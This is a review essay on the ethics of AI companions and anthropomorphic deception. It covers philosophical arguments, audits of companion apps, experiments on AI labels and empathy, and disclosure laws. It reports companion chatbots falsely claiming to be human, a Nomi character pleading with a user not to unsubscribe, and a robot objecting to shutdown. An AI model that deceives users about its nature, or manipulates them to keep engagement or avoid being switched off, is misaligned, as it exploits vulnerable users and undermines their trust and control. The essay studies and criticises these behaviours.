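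Danaher's definition covers sounds and gestures as well as words, so it can apply to a sigh. Balkenius and Johansson, in *Almost Alive*, argue that lifelike behaviour can help people without deceiving them, because they react to it instinctively, without having to believe the robot is alive. They are building a robot that moves like a person but still looks clearly robotic. A companion's sigh after bad news could work in the same way, by showing that it has registered what the user said, but a sigh when she tries to cancel her subscription would be harder to defend.

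Role-play becomes deceptive when the companion stays in character after the user has stopped playing. If she types "Are you human?" in the middle of a scene, dropping the character for one sentence may spoil the scene, but that seems less harmful than staying in character, which may leave her with a false belief about whom she has been confiding in.

### Four levels of deception

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) proposes a preliminary scale based on what a system claims about itself. A system can claim humanlikeness through its looks or behaviour. It can also claim agency, meaning that it acts independently towards goals, and selfhood, meaning that it has a lasting identity with feelings and desires of its own. Each claim builds on the one before.

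| Level | What the system claims | Example | Where it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | No humanlikeness or agency | A silent robot vacuum cleaner | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
| 1, transparent | Humanlikeness, with reminders that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" | Most applications |
| 2, implicit | Humanlikeness and agency, with no correction | "I believe in you! Keep going!" | Exercise coaching, children's learning |
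| 3, explicit | Selfhood as well | "I will miss you if you die" | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

Of the three designs for the woman whose manager humiliated her, the passing one is clearly at Level 3, since it claims to have bad days and to cry. The plain tool says it is automated, which puts it at Level 1. It isn't at Level 0 because Babel and colleagues count the use of human language as a claim to humanlikeness.

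The openly artificial design is harder to classify. It claims no inner life and answers her question honestly, which fits Level 1. But it says "I" and asks follow-up questions for an hour before she raises the subject, which fits Level 2. The framework doesn't specify how often a system has to remind people that it is a machine. Babel and colleagues say that a vacuum cleaner programmed to announce "I love to vacuum!" could return to Level 1 with a single corrective sentence. By that rule, a companion that declared its love all evening could also return to Level 1 by ending with a disclaimer.

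The scale also puts "I'm an AI, and I missed you" at the same level as "I'm human, and I missed you", although the second adds another falsehood. It is probably better to record separately what a design implies about its nature and about its feelings. The passing design misleads her about both, and the openly artificial one about neither. A fourth design would admit to being an AI but claim to have feelings. Replika can work this way, and Babel and colleagues place it at Level 3 because it tells users that it loves and misses them.

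They would require informed consent at every level, with the system explaining its aims, methods and risks in conversation. This consent would turn some deception into pretence, because a patient who has agreed that her medication app may claim to be upset knows that the claim is a technique.

The technique might still influence her. In an experiment they describe, people guessed the number of jelly beans in a jar while a small humanoid robot tried to sway them. The robot had significantly more influence when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it reported what its vision system had counted. Presumably few participants believed their answer would make the robot much happier. If so, claims of feeling can influence people who don't really believe them, and correcting the false belief would not stop that influence.

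### Sparrow's argument from delusion

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known case against artificial companions when the most advanced one on sale was AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, considers the idea of giving robot pets to lonely older people. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A robot pet feels nothing and only imitates an animal that does.
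2. The main benefits of a pet come from a relationship with a creature that shares experiences and returns affection.
3. People can get these benefits from a robot only if they believe, perhaps unconsciously, that it loves them back.
4. People have a duty to themselves, though a weak one, to see the world accurately.
5. So it is a mistake to seek comfort in this way, and makers who intend or could foresee the delusion act wrongly.

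Sparrow compares robot pets to a virtual reality machine that convinces bedridden grandparents they are going to dances and skiing downhill. He thinks few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents learned the truth and chose to stay connected.

The third premise is the weakest. Sparrow accepts that owners consciously know their pet is a robot. If they still say they love it as they would a real animal, he concludes that they must hold mistaken beliefs subconsciously. But people cry at films without believing at any level that an actor has died. Rodogno, in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, draws on philosophical work about such emotions to argue that attachment to a robot pet need not be sentimental. The comparison with fiction is good but incomplete, because a film ends after two hours and isn't designed to bring the audience back the next day.

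The second premise suits a robot dog better than a companion that can talk. The 2002 AIBO understood up to 50 voice commands, but in an hour with a chatbot, the woman might work out what she wants to say to her manager. That would help her whether or not the chatbot cared about her. But if she is comforted by the thought that someone was glad to hear from her, Sparrow's objection applies to that part of the comfort, and the size of that part can't be determined by philosophical argument.

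Some people can't easily see the world accurately. The Sharkeys point out that, on Sparrow's view, it would presumably be wrong to give a robot seal to someone with dementia, even if it eased her distress. Sparrow himself says that his argument wouldn't apply to a robot with a real personality.

*In The Hands Of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that it is unethical to substitute robots for genuine social interaction in aged care, and that economic pressure is likely to reduce the human contact residents get. This later argument doesn't depend on delusion, because a resident with no illusions about her robot could still have fewer visitors as a result of it.

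### Is simulated feeling a fake?

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, is concerned more with authenticity than with false statements. She allows that simulated thinking might be real thinking, but Danaher quotes her as saying that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". A robot that laughs, cries or expresses concern suggests a mutual relationship when only the person has anything to give. Turkle fears that people will settle for companionship without the demands of friendship, and that children who do so may not learn empathy. The Sharkeys share her concern but admit that the evidence about children is limited, partly because an experiment that raised children with only robots for friends would be unethical.

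Danaher answers Turkle with a view he calls ethical behaviourism. Like his case for robot friends, it rests on how people judge one another. His partner knows that he loves her only from how he behaves, and he doesn't think facts about brains or biology should override that evidence. He concludes that if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares, people are justified in treating its care as genuine, and that superficial state deception usually isn't deception. His view concerns what counts as good evidence of feelings and doesn't imply that feelings are nothing more than behaviour.

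Danaher requires the behaviour to be complete and consistent. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, and a robot that claims to feel affection but acts against its user's interests may be a false friend. These conditions are hard for a chatbot to meet, because it can say that it cares but can do little else.

Language models also weaken the argument in a way that was less obvious in 2020. Pain is a good explanation for a dog's whimper, but a language model's "I missed you" can be explained well without any feeling, because its training data contained many people writing just that. The words are therefore poor evidence of a feeling, though they don't prove that none exists. Even if ethical behaviourism is right, a false "yes" to "Are you human?" is still deceptive, because behaving like a human doesn't make something human.

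The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh defends emotional robots differently. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, he divides the objection into three claims and answers each:

- *The robot intends to deceive.* Robots have no intentions, and their designers usually want natural communication, not deception.
- *Its emotions aren't real.* They are artificial, but so are those of characters in films and games, and people who enjoy them don't feel cheated. It is also doubtful that human emotions always express some true inner self.
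- *It pretends to be something it isn't.* People may eventually stop minding this, if their values change and they learn to live with such machines.

Coeckelbergh would replace authenticity with appropriateness, judging an emotional response by whether it suits the situation. By this standard, "that sounds humiliating" is a good reply to the woman's story whether or not the companion feels anything. However, he also advises that designers who want people's trust should, at least for now, avoid robots that provoke any of the three complaints.

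Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares such technology to stage magic. The designer and the user create the illusion together, and the audience can enjoy a trick while knowing it is one. The Sharkeys accept this for audiences who know something about robots, but not for young children or people with cognitive impairments. The comparison is imperfect even for a well-informed adult, because a magic show is confined to a stage and ends at a set time, while a companion may message her at breakfast.

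### Counterfeit people and seemingly conscious AI

Other critics are more worried about society than about the individual user. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called AI systems that pass as human "counterfeit people". Counterfeit money harms even those who never handle it, because it makes all money less trustworthy. Dennett thought that fake people would similarly destroy the trust that society depends on, and wanted the law to punish those who make them or pass them on. The term has since entered the research literature, where *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) lists counterfeit people among AI simulations of fictitious individuals.

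Dennett's argument is strong against machines that pass as human, but it hardly applies to an openly artificial companion, just as play money doesn't undermine a currency if everyone can see what it is. The argument would also apply to a cold, businesslike chatbot that pretended to be a bank clerk, because it doesn't depend on feelings.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, made nearly the opposite argument in August 2025. He worried about AI that seems conscious, even if it never pretends to be human. He thought developers could build it within a few years by combining fluent speech, long memory, an empathetic personality and claims of experience. He predicted that many people would then believe it could suffer and would campaign for its rights, although he saw no evidence that it was conscious. He therefore wanted companies to build AI that presents itself only as AI and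 does not claim to have feelings.

Some evidence suggests that such claims affect people. Knox and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small robot either objected fearfully to being switched off or did not object. More people left it on when it objected, and many of them said they felt compassion for it. Knox and colleagues also recall Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who lost his job after campaigning publicly for the rights of the chatbot LaMDA. They worry about an "empathic shutdown problem", in which people refuse to switch off a companion they are attached to even though they think it is dangerous.

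The main objection to Suleyman's position is that he may be wrong about consciousness. A company that trains its models to deny having feelings would get the same denials from a model that had them. Knox and colleagues would make an exception for designers who believe that their system deserves moral protection. Until there is better evidence, it seems more honest for a companion not to claim feelings than to claim them for effect. If a user asks directly, it can say that it is an AI and that there is no good evidence that it feels anything.

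### What companion apps do

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines five popular companion apps chosen from a list of more than 130. The researchers recorded themselves signing up, exploring each app and then paying for a subscription, and marked every design feature or message that raised a concern. Of their 575 annotations, 171 were for anthropomorphic design.

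| What the app suggests about the character | Replika | Paradot | Nomi | Linky | HiWaifu | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has inner states | 23 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 61 |
| It can act in the physical world | 8 | 19 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 46 |
| It understands the user's feelings | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| It has a personal history | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Other human qualities | 11 | 14 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 38 |
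| All annotations | 51 | 58 | 25 | 18 | 19 | 171 |

The most common claims were about inner states, such as emotions, desires or hunger, and the rarest were about a past in the physical world. So these apps seem more likely to mislead people about what a companion feels than about what it is.

Some of this is clearly the company's decision rather than a by-product of training on human writing. At least 67 of the annotations were for the app's interface. Paradot's profiles give characters a job and a home city, like profiles on a dating app. Replika builds the same kind of claim as "I missed you" into a feature, a diary of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away.

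Linky comes closest to Dennett's counterfeits. Human users and AI characters both send messages in the app, and the notifications don't clearly show which is which.

Danaher suggests asking whose purposes a robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters for another man to sign. In these apps, the signals often serve the company's purposes. Replika's character stands in the background of the subscription screen and responds warmly when the user buys something for it. When the researchers told Nomi's character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, it begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply.

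Rauh and colleagues saw what a new user would have seen in November 2025, and the apps may have changed since. The counts are not rates, because an app with more screens offers more to annotate. The counts also don't show that anybody was deceived. A character who suggests going for a coffee may be inviting the user to play along, and many users surely understand it that way.

In early November 2026, Andelka Phillips, a law scholar at the University of Leicester, asked chatbots on five services whether they were human. Phillips quotes the answers of seven chatbots in *The Ticker Tape*, and five of those claimed, more or less, to be human.

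Three of those five were playing characters. One Character.AI chatbot played Oscar Wilde, another played a time traveller, and a Kindroid chatbot said that travelling through time complicated the matter. Anyone who starts a conversation with an Oscar Wilde chatbot has presumably agreed to some pretence.

The other two answers are harder to excuse. A chatbot on Nastia told Phillips it was "fully flesh and blood" and asked what had made her wonder. One on Nomi said it definitely thought it was human, because it had thoughts and feelings like everyone else. When Phillips asked whether anyone on the platform was an AI, it replied that it couldn't say whether it was one itself. Those two replies are inconsistent, so the Nomi chatbot would fail Danaher's consistency test.

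A different Nastia chatbot was honest in saying it was "not quite human", but its claim that it felt very much alive is doubtful. Only Pi answered plainly. It said it was an AI and then turned the conversation back to the user, much as the openly artificial design does.

The single conversations Phillips quotes show that in late 2026 an adult could ask a companion a simple question about what it was and get a false answer, but they can't show how often each service gives such answers.

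### Harmful traits without a lie

An honest companion can still harm its user. Knox and colleagues propose 18 potentially harmful traits of artificial companions. They define harm as leaving the user worse off than they would have been with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one.

| Who is mainly at risk | Traits |
|---|---|
| The user | No natural end to the relationship; the company may discontinue it; talks to many people at once; inhuman speed; exact and lasting memory; can display emotions at odds with its real state; users can edit it; others can copy it; becomes obsolete; flatters; likes the user unconditionally |
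| The user's other relationships | Anxious, possessive attachment; poor at group conversation; may offer healthier relationships than people can; tolerates subordination; tolerates abuse |
| Society | Makes people want to protect it; persuasive |

They analyse four of these in detail: the lack of an ending, discontinuation, anxious attachment and protectiveness. The links they draw from causes to traits and from traits to harms are mostly hypotheses. Some of the traits could also be advantages. For example, many users would be glad of a companion that remembers their sister's name.

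Few of the traits require the user to believe something false. A user can know that her companion is a program with no feelings and still be heartbroken when the company shuts it down, or get used to never being contradicted. But deception contributes to some other traits. Knox and colleagues trace anxious attachment and protectiveness partly to "designing for believability", which means encouraging users to suspend their disbelief about a companion's emotions and desires.

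Their remedy for anxious attachment shows how easily a kind reply can include a claim to feelings. When a user leaves to see friends, they suggest the companion could reply, "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." That is warm and close enough to true. They also suggest it could say that the user's stronger relationships make it feel calm, which is kind but claims a feeling.

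## What changes when people know it is a machine

A sympathetic reply may comfort someone less once she knows that a machine wrote it, which makes the case against deceptive companions harder to accept. Researchers have measured this effect, mostly in short exchanges between strangers, and have usually found a modest loss of comfort.

### Separating the words from the label

Chatbots and people write differently, so comparing their conversations can't isolate the effect of knowing that the writer is a machine. Researchers therefore vary who writes the replies separately from what participants are told about the writer. Some participants read replies by a person and others read replies by an AI, and the researchers tell half of each group the truth and mislead the other half.

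This gives four groups. Let *Y* be a group's average response, with a first letter for the real writer (H for human, A for AI) and a second for the label:

Label effect = ½(*Y*<sub>HH</sub> − *Y*<sub>HA</sub>) + ½(*Y*<sub>AH</sub> − *Y*<sub>AA</sub>)

Wording effect = ½(*Y*<sub>AH</sub> − *Y*<sub>HH</sub>) + ½(*Y*<sub>AA</sub> − *Y*<sub>HA</sub>)

The label effect is how much people gain from believing that a person wrote the words, and the wording effect is how much they gain from having an AI write them. The label effect minus the wording effect is *Y*<sub>HH</sub> − *Y*<sub>AA</sub>, the advantage of a person over an AI when people know which one wrote the words. That advantage can be close to zero even if the label effect is large, as long as the AI's better wording makes up for it.

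A simpler design gives everyone AI-written replies and varies only the label. Neither design shows whether the human label raises ratings or the AI label lowers them. To find out, researchers need a group that sees no label, like the one in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), an experiment in which people judge the empathy in 100 written statements.

### Early results from games and sales calls

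In 2018, Google's Duplex phoned restaurants and other businesses to make bookings, and the people who answered had no reason to suspect they were talking to a machine. Critics called this deceitful, and Google promised that Duplex would identify itself.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested what drawbacks such honesty might have. In the study, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Each person played with a human or a learning algorithm, and about half were misinformed about which.

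Overall, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. A bot that passed as human elicited more cooperation than a real human, but disclosing that it was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the advantage. The label made no significant difference in the first round, before anyone had seen the other player act. It did in the second and third, and people's bias lasted for the rest of the game. The researchers told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this had little effect on how they played.

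The bot's behavior may have caused some of the loss. When its partners betrayed it, the algorithm lowered its payoff estimate and became less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. A label can therefore change how both sides behave in a live exchange.

*Machines vs. Humans*, also from 2019, reports a much larger effect from a field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues. More than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't say they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they disclosed it before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

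That figure is a poor guide to companionship, though it is often cited as the drawback of telling people they are talking to a machine. Few people want a sales call, and learning that the caller is a machine gives them an easy excuse to end it. Buying less may even be good for them. Someone who opens a companion app has chosen to talk to a machine, so being told that it is one can hardly put them off in the same way.

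### Feeling heard

*AI can help people feel heard* (2024), by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak of the University of Southern California, measured whether people felt heard, which is closer to a companion's purpose than the sales measured in the Luo experiment. Participants recorded themselves describing a complex situation in their lives. Another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, then wrote a reply to each of them. The researchers kept human and AI replies similar in length. In the last stage, 456 people read and rated their reply, which was labelled, correctly or incorrectly, as written by a person or an AI.

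People felt more heard when they received replies written by AI rather than by humans, but labeling a reply as AI-written reduced this feeling. Bing Chat, which wrote the AI replies, offered more emotional support, while the human writers more often talked about their own experiences.

The size of each effect is easier to see in cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean teaching page that reanalyses the study's open data. Its output gives the variation due to the writer and to the label. If the four groups were of equal size, which is nearly true, those figures convert into the following differences on the seven-point scales:

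| Rating | Gain from AI-written words | Loss from the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy of the reply | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Connection to the responder | 0.67 | 0.96 |

For feeling heard, the two effects nearly cancel. A human reply labelled as human would score only about 0.1 points higher than an AI reply labelled as AI. This agrees with *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which notes that accurately labelled human and AI replies in Yin's experiment left people feeling equally heard. The human reply leads by about 0.3 points on connection, and the AI reply leads by about the same amount on accuracy.

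Matan Rubin and colleagues ran the largest set of tests, reported in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025). Across nine studies with 6,282 people, an AI wrote every reply and only the label changed. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them, and felt better after reading them. The result held across different reply lengths, response delays and language models.

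In the first of these studies, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while another participant or an AI supposedly wrote an answer. Labelling the answer as human raised perceived empathy by 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a newer model and 272 people and found a difference of 0.47. The replication was a class project, but it was independent, and its similar result makes it less likely that the lower empathy ratings under the AI label depended on the clumsy writing of older models.

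Rubin and colleagues also found that people who suspected the supposed human writer had used AI felt less empathy in the reply, even though nobody had suggested this to them. Zhao's smaller sample showed no significant effect. If the finding holds, people who use AI to polish their condolences may lose some of the benefit of writing them.

### Feeling close

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) studied an interaction somewhat closer to a relationship than a single reply. They used an online version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. The 492 participants were students in Germany. Their partner's answers came from a set written beforehand by six real people or by PaLM 2, a Google language model that had generated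 six student characters.

In the first of two studies, all participants believed that their partner was human. After personal questions, such as one about a most treasured memory, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students (4.48 versus 3.85 on a nine-point scale). After small talk, the difference was not significant. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, feelings and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. The real students may have been more guarded because, unlike the AI, they had something to lose by confiding in a stranger.

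The second study used only the personal questions and varied whether the partner was labelled as a human or an AI. Closeness averaged 4.17 with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Closeness still grew by about one point during the conversation when people thought they were talking to an AI, compared with 1.2 points when they thought it was a person.

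The study shows that an AI label reduces closeness, but not that it removes whatever advantage the AI's words had. The paper's full title adds that the AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". That claim requires the label to change the AI's advantage over the real students, and the change was not significant (*p* = 0.155).

People also wrote less to a partner labelled as an AI, about 182 words versus 198, and those who wrote less felt less close. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that the label lowers people's motivation to engage. If so, some of the loss of closeness comes from people putting less into the conversation rather than from how they judge the replies, and a companion might recover it by asking good follow-up questions.

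The experiment probably overstates the loss for an openly artificial companion, because participants in the AI-label groups read about the childhoods and friendships of something they believed to be software. An AI describing its most treasured memory is bound to sound hollow, but it could ask about the user's own memory without that problem.

Believing that they are talking to a machine doesn't always change how people respond. In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (2025), a language model wrote all the answers, and whether people thought the answers came from a person or an AI had no significant effect on closeness or romantic interest. How good and how human-like the answers seemed mattered more. *Third-party evaluators* cites an experiment with 25-minute conversations, in which people benefited from talking about their feelings whether they believed the listener was a person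 or an AI.

### Prejudice or a real loss?

Kleinert and colleagues call the effect of the AI label an "anti-AI bias", which implies that people are mistaken to rate the same words differently. A designer who accepts this might hope that the prejudice will fade, or even feel entitled to hide that the companion is a machine until it does.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider whether people might agree not to be told whether they are dealing with a machine, if that led to better cooperation. They compare this to orchestra auditions, where musicians play behind a screen so that the jury can't be prejudiced by their sex. People would have to agree to a general policy in advance, because a machine can't ask someone's permission to pass as human without revealing that it is one.

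The comparison works for a game, where both players want points, and works badly for comfort. A jury wants to hear good playing, and the player's sex has no bearing on that. But a woman who tells someone about her humiliating day may want more than well-chosen words. She may want somebody to have listened, felt sorry for her and given her time they could have spent elsewhere. She can infer from a human label that someone did this. If the machine did none of it, she isn't being unfair by valuing its reply less.

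The results give this some support. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing feelings and caring. In Zhao's replication, the label significantly affected how much the writer seemed to share the participant's feelings and to care, but not how well the writer seemed to understand. In Yin's data, the loss in connection was nearly three times the loss in accuracy. People seem fairly willing to believe that a machine has understood them, but less willing to believe that it cares.

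Some of the loss looks like prejudice. A summary of someone's situation is equally accurate whoever wrote it, yet the AI label lowered accuracy ratings by about a third of a point. If that drop roughly measures bias, bias would explain about half of the loss in feeling heard and a third of the loss in connection. The estimate is crude because people who like a reply less may rate it lower on every measure.

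In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as less empathic and less reliable when they thought it came from an AI, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation in each case, but just as easy to understand. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI did no better than advice labelled as an AI's, so a companion's maker may gain little by telling users that a person checks the replies.

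People's choices are harder to interpret. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose between a deck of replies truthfully labelled "HUMAN" and one truthfully labelled "AI". In the first three studies, with 543 people in all, they picked the human deck 57% to 62% of the time. But they rated the AI's replies higher, by more than 0.8 points out of seven in the first two studies and about 0.2 in the third, where the human replies had been selected for quality. They also thought the AI had put in more effort.

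People kept choosing what they rated lower, which could be prejudice, but the ratings may also have left out something they wanted. Someone may prefer a clumsy letter from her brother to an elegant one from a stranger and still know which is better written. However, the human writers in these three studies were research assistants, online participants and crisis responders rather than relatives, and the situations were imaginary. The preference was also modest, at around 60%. *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, from Neuroscience News, reports that participants in Rubin's research also preferred a slower empathetic reply from a person to a fast one from AI.

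The human label in these experiments was often false, so they measure the comfort of believing that somebody cared when nobody had. Participants learned the truth afterwards, in Kleinert's case by email at least two weeks later, but the researchers didn't report how close participants felt once they knew. A companion that passes as human can produce the same extra comfort until its user finds out, as she probably will over months. The loss might then be much greater than a quarter of a standard deviation, because she would have lost a friend and learned that she had been lied to.

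Someone who already knows that her companion is software has experienced most of this loss, so an honest notice takes nothing further from her. A human writer may also be the wrong comparison for her if nobody else is awake to talk to at three in the morning.

### One notice or an honest answer

Most experiments use a label at the start to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Designers of companions can disclose this in other ways, and different ways suit different people.

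A single notice is enough for someone who only needs to be told that they are talking to a machine. It would have been enough for the restaurant staff who answered Duplex's calls, since they hadn't chosen to talk to a machine and had only a minute or two to find out that they were. A single notice also doesn't interrupt later conversations. But people click through notices without reading them when they install an app, and a notice shown on the first day doesn't inform a daughter who picks up her father's tablet in the middle of a conversation.

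A companion that answers honestly when asked whether it is a machine gives users the information when they want it, without imposing it on people who already know. But the people most thoroughly deceived have no reason to ask. The companion also has to recognise a sincere question during role-play, and the false answers Phillips received show that not all companies manage this even with a plain question. An honest answer works well alongside a notice, which reaches people who wouldn't think to ask.

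### The dispute over reminders

Repeated reminders are more controversial. Supporters argue that a fluent, affectionate conversation can gradually make people act as if someone were there, even if they read at the start that it was a machine. Children, people with dementia and people who are losing touch with reality may need to be told more than once.

In 2026 the American researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that compulsory reminders that a chatbot isn't human could do harm. They doubt that reminders will protect people who seek out a chatbot to talk to, because these people already know what it is. Some confide in it for that reason, since a machine won't judge them or gossip. A reminder may also make an isolated and distressed person feel more alone if the chatbot is her only support.

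Good evidence supports their first point. Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was talking to a machine, as did the Replika user who worried about his companion between conversations, and closeness in Kleinert's study grew despite the label. If attachment doesn't depend on a mistake about what the companion is, correcting that mistake won't prevent it.

The second point is plausible but less certain. The label experiments show that an AI label makes people feel less heard and less connected on average, but they compare people with different beliefs and don't test the effect of reminding people of what they already believe. To test that, a trial would have to give regular companion users reminders at different intervals, or none, and track their loneliness and distress for several weeks. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research into when reminders help and when a companion should withhold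 them.

The wording of a reminder matters too. "You are talking to an AI", "It doesn't feel anything for you" and "You have been here for three hours" are different messages, and a user who knows the first may still benefit from the third. Suppose the woman has just typed that nobody at work would care if she disappeared. A pop-up reminding her that her companion isn't a person would be badly timed, while a suggestion that she call a friend or a crisis line would give her someone to turn to. A timer can't take account of what she has typed, so a companion that has to remind people should at least be able to delay the reminder until a calmer moment.

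### A voice that sounds synthetic

A lasting mark avoids the problem of timing because it is present throughout. In 2025 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed marking every AI voice by passing it through a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks in the television series *Doctor Who* their metallic voices.

A ring modulator multiplies the voice by a steady low tone. For a single frequency *f* in the voice and a tone at frequency *c*, the result is

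sin(2π*ft*) × sin(2π*ct*) = ½cos(2π(*f* − *c*)*t*) − ½cos(2π(*f* + *c*)*t*)

Adding a low tone splits each frequency in the voice into two, one higher and one lower. A voice with a pitch of 200 hertz also contains 400 and 600 hertz, and this even spacing is part of what makes it sound like a voice. With a 30-hertz tone, these frequencies become 170 and 230, 370 and 430, and 570 and 630. The spacing is no longer even, so the voice sounds robotic, but the words stay clear if the effect is mild. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone between 30 and 80 hertz, mixed in at a strength of at least 20%.

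The proposal to make machine voices sound robotic has several advantages. The processing is simple enough to run during a live call, and people already associate the sound with robots. Listeners don't have to read a disclosure, and anyone who joins halfway through hears the effect immediately. It would also have prevented the controversy over Duplex, because restaurants would have known from the first word that a machine was calling.

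A metallic voice that marks the speaker as a machine is less useful for companions, because users usually know what they are talking to. The companion can also still tell them that it missed them. Text would need a different mark, such as a distinctive colour for every message. Swindlers would leave the metallic effect out, so people might come to trust natural voices more than they should. If the law required the effect, people who speak through a synthesiser because of a disability would need an exemption so that they didn't have to sound like machines.

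The main unknown is whether an audible AI label would make a companion less comforting. An AI label reduces closeness somewhat in a short exchange. An audible one might reduce it more, because the user can't forget it, or less, because people get used to voices. No experiment seems to have compared a warm companion with and without an audible label over several weeks, though one would be easy to run.

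### The law in December 2026

Four sets of rules now require disclosure from companions. They mostly agree on which fact to disclose and differ on how often.

| Rule | In force since | What users must learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | That they are interacting with an AI system | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | That the companion is artificially generated and not human | Whenever a reasonable person would be misled; for known minors, also at least every three hours |
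| New York, General Business Law, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | That they are not communicating with a human | At the start, at most once a day, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation |
| China, interim measures on human-like interactive AI | 15 July 2026 | That they are interacting with AI and not a natural person | In the December 2025 draft, at first use, at each new login and on signs of over-reliance |

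The European disclosure rule covers AI systems that deal directly with people, not just companions. It requires no notice when the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant person in the circumstances, so an app that sells itself as an AI friend could argue that it needs no further notice. An app like Linky, which mixes human users with AI characters, would struggle to make that argument. When the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act in November 2025, it left this duty unchanged.

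California likewise requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled, so an adult who knowingly downloads Replika may never see one. For users the company knows are minors, the message sent every three hours must also suggest a break. New York requires reminders for adults as well as children, even if they already know they are talking to a machine, so the objection from Laestadius and Campos-Castillo applies most strongly to its law.

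New York's three-hour interval is so long that the woman who talks to her companion for an hour after work would see the notice only at the beginning. China's draft had a separate reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, which she wouldn't reach either.

The European and New York provisions regulate notices from the company and don't specifically address how the companion answers her question, "Are you human?" In California, a false "yes" would be good evidence that a reasonable person might be misled, which should at least trigger the notice. Phillips collected the false answers from Nastia and Nomi after all four sets of rules had taken effect, though none of them covers a user in Britain.

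The European, Californian and New York disclosure rules place no limit on how human-like a companion can be. It may have a human face, a hesitating voice and a made-up childhood, as long as its user gets the required notice. China's draft rules went further by barring companies from designing these services to replace people's social contact, control their minds or make them dependent. This restricts the purpose of a human-like design more than the design itself, so a company could comply while keeping all of its companion's human features.

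All four sets of rules concern what a companion is, so an app can meet the disclosure duty with the notice "I am an AI" even if its next message is "and I cried when you left". Yet the apps that Rauh and colleagues examined made claims about inner states more often than any other kind of claim.

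## Choosing how human-like a companion should be

Disclosure laws let designers choose a companion's face, its small talk and any claims it makes to have feelings. Designers can follow their own taste, copy a rival, or calibrate each feature by testing it at several strengths and choosing one based on the measured effects on users.

### How calibration works

The designer first has to decide which outcome matters. She might want users to enjoy the conversation, to be less lonely a month later or to renew their subscriptions, and the best design for one could be bad for another. She then varies one dimension of human-likeness at a time. If she gives the companion a human face and a made-up childhood in the same update, she won't know which one users reacted to. She needs to test at least three levels of that dimension to see whether the results rise and then fall, and more to locate the peak.

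She also has to keep measuring for weeks, because novelty wears off and attachment takes time to form. She needs a limit on harm, which she should set before the results show which setting is most popular.

Let *x* be the strength of the feature, *B*(*x*) the benefit after several weeks, *H*(*x*) the harm and *L* the limit. The designer looks for the *x* that gives the largest *B*(*x*), provided that

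*H*(*x*) ≤ *L*

Suppose users rate three levels of warmth at 60, 66 and 62 for enjoyment, and 4%, 9% and 7% of them become dependent. If the limit on dependence is 5%, the designer has to choose the first level, even though users like the second most. Defining harm as a share of users, as here, is safer than defining it as an average, because an average can look fine while a few people are doing very badly.

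### A trial with five strengths

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide the best example of this method so far in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning the ways an AI system invites a bond. These include humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of caring about the user.

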